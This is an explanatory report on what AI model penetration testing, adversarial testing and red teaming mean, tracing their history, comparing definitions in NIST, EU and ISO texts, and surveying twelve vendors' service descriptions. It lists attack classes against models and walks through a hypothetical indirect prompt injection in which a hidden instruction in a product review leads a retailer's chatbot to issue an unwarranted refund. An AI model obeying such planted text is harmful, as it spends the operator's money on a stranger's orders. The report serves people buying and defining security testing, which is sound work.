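# AI model penetration testing: what it means and how it differs from adversarial testing and red teaming

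## Where the three terms come from

AI model penetration testing means attacking an AI model, with its owner's permission, to find which weaknesses an attacker could exploit and what the consequences would be. The model is the trained network, such as the language model that writes a chatbot's replies. Security companies also sell this work as adversarial testing and red teaming. Adversarial testing measures how a model behaves on inputs chosen to make it fail. In cybersecurity, red teaming means attacking an organisation as a particular adversary would, but in AI the term also covers any organised search for harmful or faulty behaviour.

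Suppose a retailer asks three companies for quotes to test its customer service chatbot. One offers a penetration test, the second adversarial testing, and the third a red-team exercise. The retailer cannot tell from these names whether the quotes are for the same work. All three companies might run the same hostile prompts against the chatbot and count how many succeed. Or one might spend most of its time on the database behind the chatbot while another tests only through the chat window.

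Researchers have the same difficulty. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on comparing the results of such tests, treats "AI red teaming" as an overly broad label and works mainly with one narrow kind, jailbreaking, to keep its argument precise. It also notes that automated methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, in which evaluators score models on a standard set of tasks. The interview study *Organization Matters* (2025) asked practitioners what they counted as red teaming. Those at outsourcing firms, which test other companies' systems under contract, described it as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks. A risk-management expert compared it to content moderation done in advance. Another participant worked from a list of assigned keywords, and the team's discussions did not go beyond the list. These few interviews show that the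 meanings can differ widely, but not how common each one is.

### Origins

Penetration testing began with the time-sharing computers of the 1960s. Earlier machines ran one job after another. A time-sharing machine held several users' programs and data in memory at once, and the users sat at terminals where neither the operators nor the other users could see them. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the US military's concern with computer security to this change. By 1967 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had carried out penetration studies for the government, in which it tried to get round the security controls of early time-sharing systems. That year Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computing conference that designers must treat the programs on such a system as hostile.

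Five years later Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into computer systems to show how insecure they were. Every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson's panel still doubted the value of the exercise, because the results depended heavily on who was in the team and a failed attack left the system's security unknown. Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues were more favourable in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*. They had broken into a major time-sharing system themselves, and they described penetration testing as a cost-effective tool to use until better designs arrived.

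Clark Weissman, a member of Anderson's panel, later wrote a guideline on penetration testing for the US Navy. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, defined a penetration test as "a pseudo-enemy attack by a friendly evaluation team". He contrasted it with functional testing, which confirms that the advertised security features work, whereas a penetration test looks for unspecified capabilities that the developers may not know about. In his method, the team lists flaws that the system might have, then confirms or rejects each one, mostly by reasoning on paper and sometimes by a live trial. It then asks whether a confirmed flaw points to a more general weakness, and finally considers how to remove the flaw. US government criteria of the time required that such a test find no flaws in systems with high security ratings. That requirement is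 hard to reconcile with Anderson's warning, since a weak team will also find nothing.

Red teaming comes from military exercises. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a table-top war game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy, and RAND's Cold War simulations used red for the Soviet Union. In *Red Teaming* (2001), Sandoz described leading a red team for US Joint Forces Command, which was trying out ideas for finding and destroying mobile missile launchers. His team played the future enemy, developing its missile force and looking for ways to counter the American attacks. He insisted that a red team is "not a scripted opponent but an adaptive adversary". He also noted that people commonly used the phrase for any process that brings in a devil's advocate, so the loose sense is older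 than its use in AI.

The NSA set up red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified computer systems, according to Majumdar and colleagues. They count tiger teams among the forerunners of today's red teams, so red teaming and penetration testing share a predecessor in computing. Few people in AI knew the phrase "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

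Red teaming changed as it moved into AI. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out that it started as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking and only later became a technical procedure. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI developers have reduced it to a hunt for flaws in individual models. Automated red teaming is an example. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a setup in which one model produces attacks, a target model or application receives them, and a judge model assesses the result. This is closer to adversarial testing than to a war game because nobody has to imitate a particular adversary.

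Adversarial testing takes its adjective from machine-learning research on attacks against systems that learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first attacks through corrupted training data to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Research on classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs into categories, shaped the term's present meaning. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) showed that a neural network could fail on inputs indistinguishable from ones it handled correctly. This was puzzling, because the same networks did well on examples they had never seen. The paper suggests that such inputs are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one,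 yet they lie close to virtually every ordinary example. If so, testers have to search for these inputs deliberately, because a larger set of typical cases will not reveal the weakness.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) defined an adversarial example as an ordinary input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. They also noted that the same examples tend to fool networks with different designs and training data, so an attacker can prepare an attack on one model and try it on another.

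The same terms are now used for language models, and two of them, "red teaming" and "adversarial testing", are applied to the same datasets. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a study of red teaming, surveys datasets for the "adversarial testing" of language models. One of them is AdvBench, a 2023 collection of 500 adversarial strings for testing whether a model can be made to violate its developer's policies.

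### The model and the AI system

An AI system is the model and everything used with it. In the retailer's case, the model might be a language model rented from a developer. The system also includes the retailer's standing instructions to the model, a collection of product pages and customer reviews, software that finds relevant passages in that collection, a tool that issues refunds, the account the tool runs under, and the website and servers.

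Suppose an attacker posts a product review with a hidden instruction telling the chatbot to refund the order in full. When a customer asks about the product, the software retrieves the review and passes it to the model along with the retailer's own instructions. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction and calls the refund tool, which pays because nobody has set a limit on it.

The model's weakness here is that it does not reliably separate its operator's instructions from text it only has to read. The system has other weaknesses, since it accepts text from strangers and lets the model spend money without a check. A tester with access only to the model could show that it obeys planted text, but would not learn that the company could lose money. A tester who examined only the servers might find nothing wrong. The repairs also differ, since the retailer cannot retrain a rented model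 but can require an employee to approve refunds.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers target the weakest part, whether it is a model or other software. Components that are safe separately can be vulnerable in combination, and with suitable controls an engineer can build a secure system from insecure parts. Testing the model alone therefore does not establish whether the system is secure or vulnerable. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) sets out when a red-team scenario becomes a penetration-test finding. The tester has to show a feasible path by which an attacker influences the AI, and then link the resulting behaviour to a failure in what the system is meant to do. In the refund example, the tester has to show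 that the system issues the refund, not only that the chatbot agrees to it.

### Attack classes and levels of access

Seven kinds of attack recur in descriptions of these tests. The definitions below largely follow Vassilev and colleagues.

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong, while the input still resembles the original. Researchers have made a vision model take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign in this way.
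- Data poisoning: the attacker inserts or changes examples in the training data, so that the model learns something the attacker wants it to learn.
- Model extraction: the attacker works out details of the model's design or its parameters, the numbers that training has set.
- Membership inference: the attacker determines whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.
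- Model inversion: the attacker uses the model to reconstruct sensitive content of the training data. The nearest entry in the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues is "data reconstruction".
- Prompt injection: the attacker supplies text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In the direct form the attacker types the text into the conversation. In the indirect form the attacker plants it in material that the model will read, as in the product review.
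- Jailbreak: a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse, and one message can be both. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around the restrictions on what the model may produce. Prompt injection exploits the mixing of untrusted text with the operator's instructions, and it can do damage without any forbidden output, for example by making a shop's chatbot issue an unwarranted refund.

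A tester's options also depend on access to the model. In a white-box test, the tester has full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but the test shows how the model performs in the worst case and whether a defence holds against someone who knows how it works. In a black-box test, the tester knows little or nothing about how the model works internally and can only send inputs and observe outputs, as a customer would. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interfaces available for normal use. Grey-box tests fall between the two. For example, the tester might know the model's design but not its parameters, or have the parameters but not the training data.

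How the retailer gets the model may limit its choice of test. If it rents the model through an interface that returns only outputs, it has no parameters to give the testers, so a white-box test needs the developer's cooperation. If anyone can download the model's parameters, attackers can too, so a purely black-box test would underestimate what they can do.

### Tests of AI and tests with AI

"AI penetration testing" can also mean using AI to attack ordinary software and networks, and this ambiguity can further mislead a buyer. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) evaluates language models as penetration testers and cites attempts to automate the work with AI going back to 2018. The retailer could buy such a service and receive a careful report on its web server with nothing about the chatbot.

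"AI penetration testing" can mean testing an AI system or using AI to run the test, and both can involve the same AI agent. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) covers attacks on AI agents that carry out penetration tests. It excludes weaknesses in the infrastructure under test, since finding those is the agent's job. An attack on such an agent is a test of AI, while the agent's own attack on a company network is a test with AI. This report covers tests of AI, whether a person or a program carries them out.

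To compare its quotations, the retailer has to look past the titles at what each company would do. Five parts of a test matter for this, and the comparison of the three names takes them in the following order:

- the target: the model alone, or the system around it as well
- the imitated attacker: who the tester pretends to be, with what access, knowledge and resources, and for what goal
- the search for attacks: how the tester finds inputs that work, by hand or by program
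- the criterion of success: what has to happen before an attempt counts, for instance a forbidden sentence or a paid refund
- measurement and retest: how the tester counts and grades the successes, and how anyone checks afterwards that a repair has worked.

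## How standards and laws define the terms

The retailer could try to avoid confusion by putting an official definition into its contract. Several exist, but they were written for different purposes and do not fit together. Definitions of penetration testing describe attacks on computer systems in general. Definitions of AI red teaming are more recent and cover faults that involve no attacker. The EU's AI law requires adversarial testing without defining it.

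### Penetration testing at NIST

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways round the security features of an application, system or network. The guide was written for US federal agencies, and other organisations may use it voluntarily. Most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. Testers plan the work, gather information about the target, compare it with databases of known vulnerabilities, and attack. They often use what they learn from an attack to gather more information. A vulnerability scanner checks only whether a weakness might exist and does not exploit it to confirm.

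The guide lists eight kinds of weakness that testers usually exploit, such as incorrect security settings and file permissions. All eight are faults in ordinary software or its configuration. Insufficient input validation comes closest to an attack on a language model. In the guide's example, a web application puts a user's text into a database query without checking it, and the database carries out commands hidden in the text. Prompt injection also relies on mixing untrusted text with instructions, so an experienced penetration tester would recognise it.

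NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from 2020, defines the target more broadly. Its control CA-8 calls for penetration testing of "systems or system components", and the organisation chooses which ones to test and how often. CA-8 does not mention AI models, but components can be hardware, software or firmware, so an organisation that treats its model as a software component could name it as the target. However, the control specifies testers with expertise in network, operating system or application security, who may know nothing about adversarial examples. NIST did not change CA-8 when it updated the catalogue in August 2025.

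The catalogue lists red team exercises as an enhancement of CA-8, meaning an addition to the basic control. A red team simulates an adversary's attempts to compromise the organisation's "mission and business functions" and assesses how well the organisation can defend itself. The team may attack software and also deceive employees by telephone or email. NIST considers these exercises most effective when experienced penetration testers conduct them.

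The two NIST documents distinguish penetration testing from red teaming in different ways. According to the catalogue, penetration testing may be mainly laboratory work, while red team exercises can reflect real-world conditions. Scarfone and colleagues describe penetration testers who attack live systems, get past physical security, and pose as help-desk staff to obtain passwords. They also think a penetration test can show how well defenders detect and respond to an attack, which the catalogue assigns to red teams.

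Their guide also describes covert testing, in which senior management approves the test but the IT staff do not know about it. Its purpose is to examine how much damage an adversary could do, so the testers do not try to find every vulnerability. To mirror a specific adversary, the testers also need data about that threat. This is very close to what the catalogue calls a red team exercise.

### A penetration test that is a red team test

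EU financial law combines the terms "penetration testing" and "red team" in one definition. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation on the computer security of banks, insurers and other financial firms, defines "threat-led penetration testing" (TLPT) as a framework that mimics real attackers' methods in a controlled "intelligence-led (red team) test". The test is tailored to the firm, uses information about likely attackers and how they work, and targets the firm's most important systems while they are in use. Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires firms that regulators identify to carry out such a test at least every three years, though regulators can shorten or lengthen the interval for a particular firm.

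The European Commission drafted the technical rules for these tests in accordance with an existing framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). The EU therefore put a form of red teaming into law under the name of penetration testing. Article 25 of DORA also lists ordinary penetration testing among the more routine tests that a financial firm can use. *Is threat led penetration testing the new penetration testing*, an article by the consultancy Deloitte, says the EU's name for the test has confused people and maintains that the test has little in common with a conventional penetration test.

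This overlap has nothing to do with AI. A DORA test could cover a bank's fraud-detection model if the model ran in a live system that supported a critical function. But the testers would be imitating a particular attacker, and if that attacker had an easier way in, they might never test the model.

### Red teaming of AI systems

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with its developers. Red teams would use adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. Developers of the most powerful models had to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

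This differs greatly from the cybersecurity sense. In a covert security test, the defenders do not know they are being tested, whereas under the order, testers and developers were expected to cooperate. A model can also produce discriminatory output without being attacked, for example when a job applicant asks it an ordinary question.

NIST's guidance on generative AI, AI 600-1 (July 2024), classes red teaming as a form of structured public feedback, alongside field testing, and allows for teams drawn from the general public as well as teams of experts. But it also recommends red teaming to check resistance to prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction. Few members of the public could carry out a membership inference attack, though they might well find offensive answers.

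Two months after the executive order was revoked, NIST published a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues that reuses wording from the order's definition. It defines red teaming in an AI context as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities". It keeps the order's mentions of undesirable behaviour and misuse but omits the controlled environment and the collaboration with developers. Because the methods are only "often" adversarial, a test that does not imitate an attacker would still qualify as red teaming.

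Their definition applies to an "AI system", but they use that phrase interchangeably with "AI technology" and "AI applications", and "system" can also include the surrounding organisation or society. If the retailer copied the definition into its contract, it would still have to specify whether the test included the refund tool.

An international text is in preparation. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have planned a document on red teaming, TS 42119-7, as part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* series on testing. It is to provide guidance for all types of AI system, whatever the technology. The planned contents are:

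- definitions specific to the red teaming of AI
- the identification of risks, objectives and routes of attack
- methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, in line with the ISO/IEC 29119 software-testing standards where appropriate
- procedures for documenting and reporting findings
- recommendations on fitting red teaming into the life cycle of an AI system.

The document is still at an early stage, with no published text to cite in a contract. ISO/IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, which means only that it had entered a committee's work programme. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026.

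Other parts of the series are further along. ISO/IEC published Part 2, an overview of AI testing, in November 2025, and a working group has drafted Part 8, on generative systems that take in text and return text. Part 8 is meant to build on the red-teaming document, and ISO/IEC describes red teaming there as a way to assess quality, which "encompasses safety".

### Whether red teaming has lost its security half

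This emphasis on safety worried the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University soon after the DEF CON exercise of August 2023. Its article *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* describes how thousands of people signed up to write prompts that would make eight language models misbehave, for instance by confidently giving a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. CSET considers this closer to stress testing than to red teaming in the cybersecurity sense. It argues that a definition built around prompts favours safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defending a system against malicious people).

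Testing a model only with prompts can miss serious attacks, such as copying the model to use it without the developer's restrictions, poisoning its training data, or taking information it can reach through a connected service. Many AI systems do not accept written instructions, so testers cannot use prompts on them. CSET also warned regulators that requiring "red teaming" without an agreed definition would leave the term open to almost any interpretation. It wanted a shared definition that covered both safety and security, and regarded red teaming as one phase of a broader testing process.

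The article cites evidence that some companies had kept the security half. In blog posts, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA described testing the security of the underlying models as well as the applications. Google described attempts to steal a model and to plant a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. These are the companies' own descriptions, and CSET points out that smaller developers may lack the money and security staff to do the same.

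Prompting can also be a security test. One of the DEF CON challenges was to make a model reveal a fictitious credit card number, which tests whether it protects confidential data. In the retailer's case, an attacker needs only text to obtain an unwarranted refund. So the argument that red teaming no longer includes security testing goes too far, but its warning to buyers is sound. Under both the executive order's definition and NIST's later one, a company could test only for offensive answers and correctly call the work red teaming.

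### Adversarial testing in EU law, and security testing at ETSI

Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article separately requires them to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A provider could therefore do extensive adversarial testing for dangerous capabilities without checking whether anyone could steal the model, although the second requirement would still oblige it to guard against theft.

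The EU AI Act does not define adversarial testing, but an annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, also treats red teaming as one method of adversarial testing.

Renting a model does not by itself give the retailer duties under Article 55. The developer may have such duties, and its test results could help the retailer, but they would cover the model, not the refund tool or the reviews the retailer feeds into the model.

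The European standards body ETSI sets basic cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems in its standard EN 304 223, which uses the term "security testing". As part of a security assessment, developers must test the models, applications and systems they release. Operators must test a system before putting it into use, and should choose independent testers with skills relevant to AI. This standard is more practical for the retailer than Article 55 because it includes a testing requirement for operators.

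### The definitions compared

The table lists these texts by date. The ISO/IEC entry is a plan. The entries for the AI Act, the code of practice and ETSI show how each text uses a term, because none of the three texts defines it here.

| Text | Date | Term | Object tested | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarfone and colleagues (NIST SP 800-115) | September 2008 | Penetration testing | Application, system or network | Find ways round security features | Guidance for US federal agencies, voluntary for others |
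| NIST SP 800-53, control CA-8 | September 2020 | Penetration testing | Systems or system components | Find vulnerabilities that adversaries could exploit | Current control |
| NIST SP 800-53, CA-8(2) | September 2020 | Red team exercise | The organisation and its systems | Assess security and the ability to defend | Enhancement of CA-8 |
| European Union, DORA, Article 3(17) | December 2022 | Threat-led penetration testing | A financial firm's critical live systems | Test them against the methods of real attackers | Binding |
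| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | AI red-teaming | AI system | Find flaws and vulnerabilities, including harmful outputs | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2024 | Adversarial testing | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Identify and reduce systemic risks | Binding |
| NIST AI 600-1 | July 2024 | AI red-teaming | AI system | Find flaws, harmful outputs and vulnerabilities | Voluntary |
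| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2e2025) | March 2025 | Red teaming | AI system | Find flaws, vulnerabilities and risks of misuse | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Registered April 2025 | Red teaming | All types of AI system | Guide the planning, conduct and reporting of assessments | In preparation |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Adversarial testing | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Assess systemic risks | Voluntary |
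| ETSI EN 304 223 | December 2025 | Security testing | AI models, applications and systems | Assess security before release and use | Voluntary standard |

The texts differ on which term includes which. NIST's catalogue lists a red team exercise as an addition to penetration testing, while DORA defines one kind of penetration testing as a red team test. The AI Act gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing, and Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial methods as tools that red teams often use. A contract that uses one of these terms should therefore say which text's definition applies.

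The terms differ more consistently in purpose. The definitions of penetration testing all involve an attacker and a security weakness, while those of AI red teaming also cover faults that appear without an attack. If the retailer's chatbot gave an ordinary customer false information about returns, a red team could report it under NIST's AI definition, but a penetration tester would have nothing to report under the 2008 definition because nobody had bypassed a security feature.

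None of these texts defines "model penetration testing". The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues, which covers attacks on AI in detail, defines model extraction, model poisoning and red teaming, but not penetration testing, model penetration testing or adversarial testing. The AI Act's list of definitions doesn't include those three terms either. The ISO/IEC document might add a definition, though its published scope mentions only terms specific to red teaming. A national or industry rule outside this group could also define the term. Industry guides, such as those on testing from the security non-profit OWASP, do not have the standing of a law or a formal standard.

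CA-8 is the nearest official basis for the phrase because it allows penetration testing of a single component. A buyer could name the model as that component and use the definition unchanged. The contract would still have to specify what counts as exploiting a vulnerability in a model, because CA-8 does not.

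## What security companies sell under each name

No official text defines model penetration testing, so each company that sells it decides what the phrase covers. Service descriptions show how companies use the three names, and the retailer will read these descriptions before it asks for quotes. But they are advertisements, so they are poor evidence of how testers work or how secure AI systems are.

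The comparison below covers twelve English-language descriptions from eleven firms, hand-picked from those that publish enough detail about their methods to compare. They include one firm that uses the phrase "AI model penetration testing" and one that sells penetration tests and red-team exercises as separate products. Because of this selection, the counts cannot show how common a practice is in the market.

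### Three services under one name

NetSPI's *AI/ML Penetration Testing*, a 2026 data sheet from an American testing firm, offers three quite different services under its title.

Large language model (LLM) web application testing checks whether attackers can make a feature such as a chatbot leak private data or take harmful actions. NetSPI combines automated scanning with manual work and will test an application built on any model. The service is ordinary application testing with AI attacks added. It would suit the retailer, whose refund tool puts its money at risk.

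NetSPI's LLM benchmarking and jailbreaking service reports security metrics and how they change over time. NetSPI recommends monthly testing because applications and models change. It builds a test harness (software for running the tests) when a client signs up, and may charge more if the application later changes enough to require modifying the harness. The service covers content moderation and extends "beyond traditional security" to bias and data drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives. A monthly score is closer to adversarial testing than to a penetration test, since it can show how often a model fails without showing what an attacker would gain.

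Custom AI testing is the only one of the three that includes NetSPI's full set of attacks on the model itself, such as model extraction, membership inference, inversion and evasion. NetSPI also interviews the client's staff and reviews how they collected and cleaned the training data and which algorithms and settings they chose. This review is more like an audit than an attack, but it could show the testers where to attack. The retailer rents its model, so it could supply very little of this information.

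A client who asks NetSPI for "AI/ML penetration testing" could therefore get an attack on a chatbot, a monthly score or an inspection of training data. The title covers all three, but NetSPI explains the differences clearly enough in the text that follows.

NetSPI has also regrouped its services. Its current service page, *AI / LLM Penetration Testing*, no longer lists benchmarking and jailbreaking by name, and it offers metrics and trends under "continuous AI penetration testing". The page adds a service in which consultants check the findings of AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. Those tools may have examined ordinary software, so the heading now covers some tests done with AI as well as tests of AI. XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, uses "AI pentesting" to mean testing by AI.

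### The model, the application and the name

IBM's *X-Force Red Testing Services for AI*, a brief from May 2024 by the company's team of professional hackers, divides the work by target into four areas:

- Application testing looks for vulnerabilities in AI applications and their interfaces, but not in "the underlying model itself".
- Pipeline testing attacks the systems that the client uses to train and adjust models. For example, the testers might assess what an intruder could do from a data engineer's compromised computer.
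- Platform testing examines hosted services such as Amazon SageMaker for insecure settings and connections that could lead to the theft of a model or confidential data.
- Model safety and security testing tries to make the model produce harmful content, reveal whether a record was in its training data, or give up its parameters.

In its brief, IBM uses "AI red teaming" for the work on models and "traditional red teaming" for the work on the pipeline, but it promotes the whole service by warning of the harm that a bad penetration test can do. Thompson, who heads the IBM team, announced the service in *Evolving red teaming for AI environments*. He presents all four areas as red teaming and argues that applications, platforms and training environments receive too little attention compared with models.

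NetSPI and IBM both offer to extract a model and to determine whether a record was in its training data, but NetSPI calls this penetration testing and IBM calls it AI red teaming. At IBM, the retailer would have to order application testing separately from model testing.

In *Pentest of AI/LLM Systems*, the German firm usd AG promises to test how a company has implemented a language model in its application, as opposed to "the isolated language model". Its testers trace how untrusted text moves through the system, and check what data an attacker could take out and what the model's tools have permission to do. The firm says it takes this approach because a prompt injection matters only if it creates a real risk for that client.

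However, usd also checks whether alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave acceptably, prevents misinformation, unethical answers and statements that could create legal liability. How well this training works depends largely on the model, even if the tester reaches it through the client's application. The firm repeats its attacks and measures how often they succeed, as in adversarial testing. Its "pentest" therefore includes much of what other companies sell as adversarial testing or red teaming.

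SRLabs, another German firm, describes a narrower service than usd's in *AI Security*. It tests exposed settings and access rights first and the model last, and it follows an attack on the model until it causes a real action, because "odd output on its own is not a vulnerability". It turns down work that is mainly about alignment, harmful content or bias. If the retailer's chatbot could be made to insult customers, usd's checks would cover the problem, but SRLabs would probably not report it unless it also led to a real action.

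In *AI Security Testing Services*, the risk consultancy Kroll offers language model assessments only as part of a web application penetration test. It also gives clients a questionnaire about the model and its training data, to help its consultants assess parts of the system they cannot access.

### Twelve descriptions compared

The other firms in the sample also differ in their use of the names. IOActive's *AI/ML Security Services* and KoreLogic's *AI Security Testing* have neutral titles, but KoreLogic's services include penetration tests and "Adversarial AI Testing". Praetorian's *LLM Penetration Testing* uses "AI penetration testing" and "LLM red-team assessments" for what appears to be a single service. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* has the heading "AI Penetration Testing Services". Evolve Security's *AI Penetration Testing* includes adversarial testing as one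 step in a penetration test, listing "Adversarial Input Testing" as the last of eight phases.

HackerOne, which organises tests by independent security researchers, offers LLM application penetration testing and AI red teaming as separate products, described in *H1 LLM Application Pentest* and *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*.

TechMagic's *Penetration Testing Service for AI Systems* contains the phrase "AI model penetration testing", but the service covers more than the model. Its eight steps include deceptive inputs and checks on training data, as well as tests of interfaces, user permissions and faulty settings. The tools TechMagic lists, such as Burp Suite and Nmap, are for testing websites and networks. Its testers may also have tools for attacking models, but a client could not tell from the phrase or the list.

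The table uses the seven attack classes defined earlier: evasion, data poisoning, model extraction, membership inference, model inversion, prompt injection and jailbreaks. A missing class means only that the company does not mention it. Some entries required judgement because companies use different words for the same attack. TrustedSec, for example, calls jailbreaks a form of evasion.

| Firm | Label | Target | Access | Attack classes | Checklist or open search | Deliverable |
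|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetSPI | AI/ML penetration testing | Application, model or training process, depending on the service | Training process and settings for custom work; otherwise not stated | All except poisoning | Both | Metrics, trends and recommended controls |
| IBM | Testing services for AI; "AI red teaming" for the model | Application, pipeline, platform and model, as separate areas | Not stated | All except inversion | Structured method, manual and automated | Prioritised report with estimated financial losses |
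| IOActive | AI/ML security services | Model, data, application and infrastructure | White-box where the client allows it | All except inversion | Open search, "beyond checklists" | Attack prompts, logs, replay scripts and retest |
| Praetorian | AI penetration testing; LLM red-team assessments | Whole AI system | Not stated | All except evasion | Both | Risk scores, fixes and follow-up check |
| KoreLogic | AI security testing | Whole AI system | Not stated | All except inversion | Guided by published frameworks | Summary, technical findings and plan for repairs |
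| usd AG | Pentest | The client's implementation of the model | Not stated | Prompt injection, jailbreaks | Attack scenarios for each client, plus standard lists | Success rates and reproducible findings |
| TechMagic | AI model penetration testing | Model, data, interfaces and permissions | Training process and settings; otherwise not stated | Evasion, poisoning, inversion, prompt injection | Eight fixed steps | Findings, likely impact and fixes |
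| TrustedSec | LLM assessment; AI penetration testing | The model's connections to web applications | Not stated | Poisoning, inversion, prompt injection, jailbreaks | Mostly manual, guided by risk lists | Technical findings and their root causes |
| Evolve Security | AI penetration testing | Model, interfaces, retrieval software and agents | Agreed access to the model, interfaces or a test copy | Prompt injection, jailbreaks | Eight fixed phases | Ranked findings, proof and retest |
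| HackerOne (pentest) | LLM application pentest | Application, model, retrieval software and agents | Not stated | All except evasion and extraction | Checklist of 89 test cases | Report for auditors and optional retest |
| HackerOne (red teaming) | AI red teaming | Models and systems that the client selects | Test accounts and documentation recommended | Evasion, prompt injection, jailbreaks | Open search towards set objectives | Report on threats, failures and jailbreaks |
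| SRLabs | AI agent assessment | Application first, model last | As a user, then with the prompts, then with the code | Prompt injection, jailbreaks | Open search in a fixed order | Confirmed findings and what the testers ruled out |

Half of the descriptions do not state how much access the testers get, so the retailer would have to ask.

### Structured tests and open-ended ones

Several vendors distinguish AI penetration testing from AI red teaming, mostly by method. In HackerOne's *How to Choose the Right AI Testing Approach*, Bozdemir describes penetration testing as structured and driven by checklists, and red teaming as exploring creative misuse to expose problems that scripts miss. Patel (2026), the chief executive of Redfox Cybersecurity, calls AI pentesting a "structured, scoped" assessment. Redfox Cybersecurity calls red teaming "inherently open-ended" and gives the example of a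 team that spends two weeks on a chatbot without running an automated scanner.

Hatagale, of the vendor SecureLayer7, instead defines red teaming by its goal. The client names an outcome, such as extracting a customer's record through a support assistant, and the team pursues it by whatever route works. In a penetration test, he says, testers go through a list of risk categories. Alice, which also sells AI security services, says penetration testing looks for specific technical flaws, as opposed to broader weaknesses across models, data and processes.

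These accounts are not quite consistent. A team with one named goal has a narrower task than a team told to explore freely. HackerOne's red teaming is also "scoped", with a threat model agreed in advance and a fixed period of 15 or 30 days, so a scope does not distinguish it from a penetration test. Using a checklist is also a poor way to identify penetration testing as security specialists have understood it, because Weissman's 1995 method required the team to think up possible flaws itself.

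The table only partly supports the vendors' distinction. The pentests from HackerOne, Evolve Security and TechMagic follow fixed lists or steps. But usd's pentest uses attack scenarios built for each client, and NetSPI sells both a benchmark and custom attacks under that name. IOActive claims to go beyond checklists and uses neither name in its title.

The client can tell even less from the name about which attacks the firm will test. All twelve descriptions mention prompt injection, so the retailer could expect any of these firms to offer a test for it, and all but TechMagic's include jailbreaks. Work sold as penetration testing ranges from two classes of attack at usd and Evolve Security to six at NetSPI. The five firms that list six of the seven classes sell the work as penetration testing, AI red teaming, both, or general AI security testing.

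Only one row describes a separate red-teaming product, so the table is weak evidence of what vendors mean by "red teaming". Other vendors' usage suggests that the name is no more reliable than the others. The first component of CrowdStrike's *AI Red Team Services* is penetration testing of AI applications against a published list of ten common risks. Other components include imitating an adversary, and CrowdStrike also offers exercises in which a red team attacks while a blue team tries to detect it. Trail of Bits, a security research firm, uses "AI red teaming" for assessing the cybersecurity threats that models pose to others. A client who buys "red teaming" could therefore get a test against a list of common risks, a simulated attack on its staff and systems, or an assessment of how a model could help criminals.

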